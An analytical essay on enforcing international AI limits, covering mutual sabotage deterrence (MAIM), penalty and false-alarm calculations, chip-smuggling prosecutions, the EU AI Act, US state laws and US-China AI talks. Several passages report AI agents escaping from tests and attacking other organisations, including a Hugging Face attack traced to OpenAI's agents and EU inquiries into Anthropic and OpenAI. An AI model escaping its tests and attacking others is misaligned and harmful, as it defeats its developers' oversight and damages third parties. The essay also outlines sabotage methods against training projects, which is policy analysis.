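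If one country tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals have a strong reason to disable the project, because they may end up at its mercy if it succeeds or suffer a disaster if it loses control of the system. They would start with espionage and could move on to covert sabotage, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data. They could then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with malicious software, later fire missiles at the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expects this response has much less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty.

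MAIM does not require several governments to agree on a penalty, because any rival can act alone. Successful sabotage also takes away the gain, which reduces the need for further punishment. But sabotage has to succeed most of the time. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if completed. If rivals stop it half the time, its average gain after costs is still 30. They would have to stop it more than 80% of the time to make it unprofitable.

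They would also have to find the project and disable it before it was nearly finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is realistic because an attempt to build superintelligence would need an enormous data centre that satellites could easily see. Hackers could spy on most AI companies through a flaw in office chat software or a phone. Burying the data centre could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could attack it during construction.

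This is plausible for the largest computer in the world, but much less so for 100,000 H100s in a disguised factory, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Even at a known site, rivals have to work out what the chips are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but says they would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them.

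*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects mutual deterrence to slow both sides down, which it prefers to a race. But if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, is also among the critics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). His essay is about what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

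A more basic objection concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a government that is considering a nuclear first strike. Let *V* be the value of victory, *D* the damage from a nuclear war, *I* the cost of the attempt, and *π* the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. Striking pays only if

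*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

With *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, victory must be worth more than 1,020 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and more than 9,100 to justify one with a one-in-ten chance. The threat of retaliation therefore makes a first strike very unattractive. The paper argues that this protection is missing in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, because whoever first built a system they controlled would dominate everyone else and nobody could retaliate.

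The assumption of total dominance is strong. A rival's nuclear missiles would still work on the day the training run ended, and it is uncertain how soon an AI could find a way to neutralise them. MAIM also relies on action before the project is finished. But if the paper is right about dominance, a rival that detects the project too late would have no later opportunity to respond.

The victim of covert sabotage may blame a software fault, since AI training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will probably try again. Open sabotage gives a clearer warning at a greater risk of war.

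Governments could also mistake an accident for sabotage. OpenAI needed about nine days to identify its own agents as the probable source of the Hugging Face attack. If escaped agents had damaged a Chinese data centre instead, Beijing might have mistaken this for a US attack and responded before anyone found the real cause.

To reduce such risks, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to build data centres far from cities. A government could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of a rival's projects. AI systems might one day examine the code on site and report only whether the project kept to its declared limits. The two sides could also share off-switches. With these additions, MAIM would need much of the verification that a treaty needs. The treaty by Scher and colleagues also ultimately relies on the threat of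 attack. The main difference is that under the treaty, governments would agree on the limits before they threaten each other.

### Automatic responses

Both proposals leave it to governments to decide whether to respond, so a violator can hope they won't. In the earlier calculation, the penalty needed rose from 11 to 122 when the rival responded to only half the violations it detected. If a response followed every detection unless someone stopped it, as with a snapback, a penalty of 11 would again be enough.

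But an automatic rule also punishes the innocent when the evidence is wrong. Let *f* be the probability that a government suffers the penalty although it complied. If a violator keeps its gain when caught, cheating is worth *G* − *pS* and complying is worth −*fS*. Compliance is at least as good when

(*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ *G*.

With *G* = 100 and *p* = 0.9, the penalty has to be 111 if there are no false accusations (*f* = 0), 125 if *f* is 0.1, and 200 if *f* is 0.4. False accusations make compliance less attractive, because a government that may be penalized even if it complies loses less by cheating.

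False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose inspectors make 200 checks a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If someone commits a violation once in ten years and inspectors catch 90% of violations, about 96% of all alarms will be false. Requiring two independent signs of a violation, each with the same error rates, would cut this to about 20%, but it would also lower the chance of catching a violation from 90% to 81%.

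The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. A government can resume chip deliveries that it stopped by mistake, but it cannot undo an air strike. It would therefore make sense to automate only the milder steps, such as an inspection or a halt in deliveries. The Reagan administration's probably mistaken charge about Soviet nuclear tests would have done little harm if it had automatically led only to measurements at the test site.

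Great powers may refuse automatic penalties, since the United States and China would have to accept them against themselves. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan for punishments that it could not veto.

### Smuggled chips

Governments already enforce some rules on AI, mostly against companies and their employees. American export controls start with prevention, because a company needs a licence before it ships advanced AI chips to China. If smugglers ignore the rule, the government can only try to seize the chips on the way or prosecute the smugglers later.

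In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. One of the men, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, about three years later. The second, a co-founder of the company, is still awaiting the outcome of his case, and the third is a fugitive.

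Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At the price used for the reference agreement, that sum would buy about 16,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six months. The comparison is rough because the servers held several kinds of chips. Prosecutors announced the charges ten months after those shipments, so a buyer with a data centre ready could have finished a forbidden run by then.

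The case also shows how smugglers can fool an inspector. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker put thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse before a Commerce Department inspection and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Under Shavit's proposed scheme, inspectors would also read data from the chips, data that a dummy server could not supply.

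A second case took about as long. On 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The arrest came nearly two years or more after the last of those shipments.

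Some advanced chips may reach Chinese companies without being smuggled. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some of these companies later leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States does not need an export licence, so the first check may come only when the chips leave the country.

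### Laws on AI companies

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties of the AI laws considered here. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

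A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. It might accept that risk if it expected to earn much more from a model. Losing the European market would be harder to treat as a business expense, because it would take away part of those earnings.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned the security and testing of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

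In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported that formal proceedings might begin before the end of the year or in January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent the companies requests for information. A January start would come about six months after the attack on Hugging Face.

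It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers training. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A European Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The law also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret government training run would probably fall outside it.

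In the United States, several states have passed their own laws. California's applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the reference agreement. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law forbids large training runs. The fines are tiny compared with the $625 million cost of the chips in the earlier example, and companies may worry more about bad publicity.

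### Promises without penalties

A company that ignored the White House accord of September 2026 would face no legal penalty, because the accord is voluntary. The agreements on AI between the United States and China are even looser. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington, they announced that they would continue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages from both governments. Those passages set no limits on AI, provide for no inspections, and name no consequence for a government that fails to report an incident.

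The White House promised another exchange by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said before travelling to China that the talks would cover how to test advanced models and how the two sides could warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next formal dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that dialogue took place.

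Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA notes that this does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Without an agreed text, the two governments could easily disagree about whether a particular weapon broke the promise, before they even discussed a penalty.

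A stricter agreement does not look close. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but such a general call commits China to very little.

### Companies and governments

Fines and prison sentences for companies and their employees do not show that governments can bind each other. A court can seize a company's assets if it refuses to pay, but a government can change its laws, exempt its own military, or refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

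Under an AI agreement, each government would still need domestic law to stop its own companies from breaking the rules. The prosecutors who pursue smugglers would also pursue companies that ignored the treaty. Domestic law would not help if the government itself had ordered the secret run. In Lui's case, the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. If a jury convicted Lui, an American court could send him to prison for up to 20 years, but it could not make Beijing return the servers.
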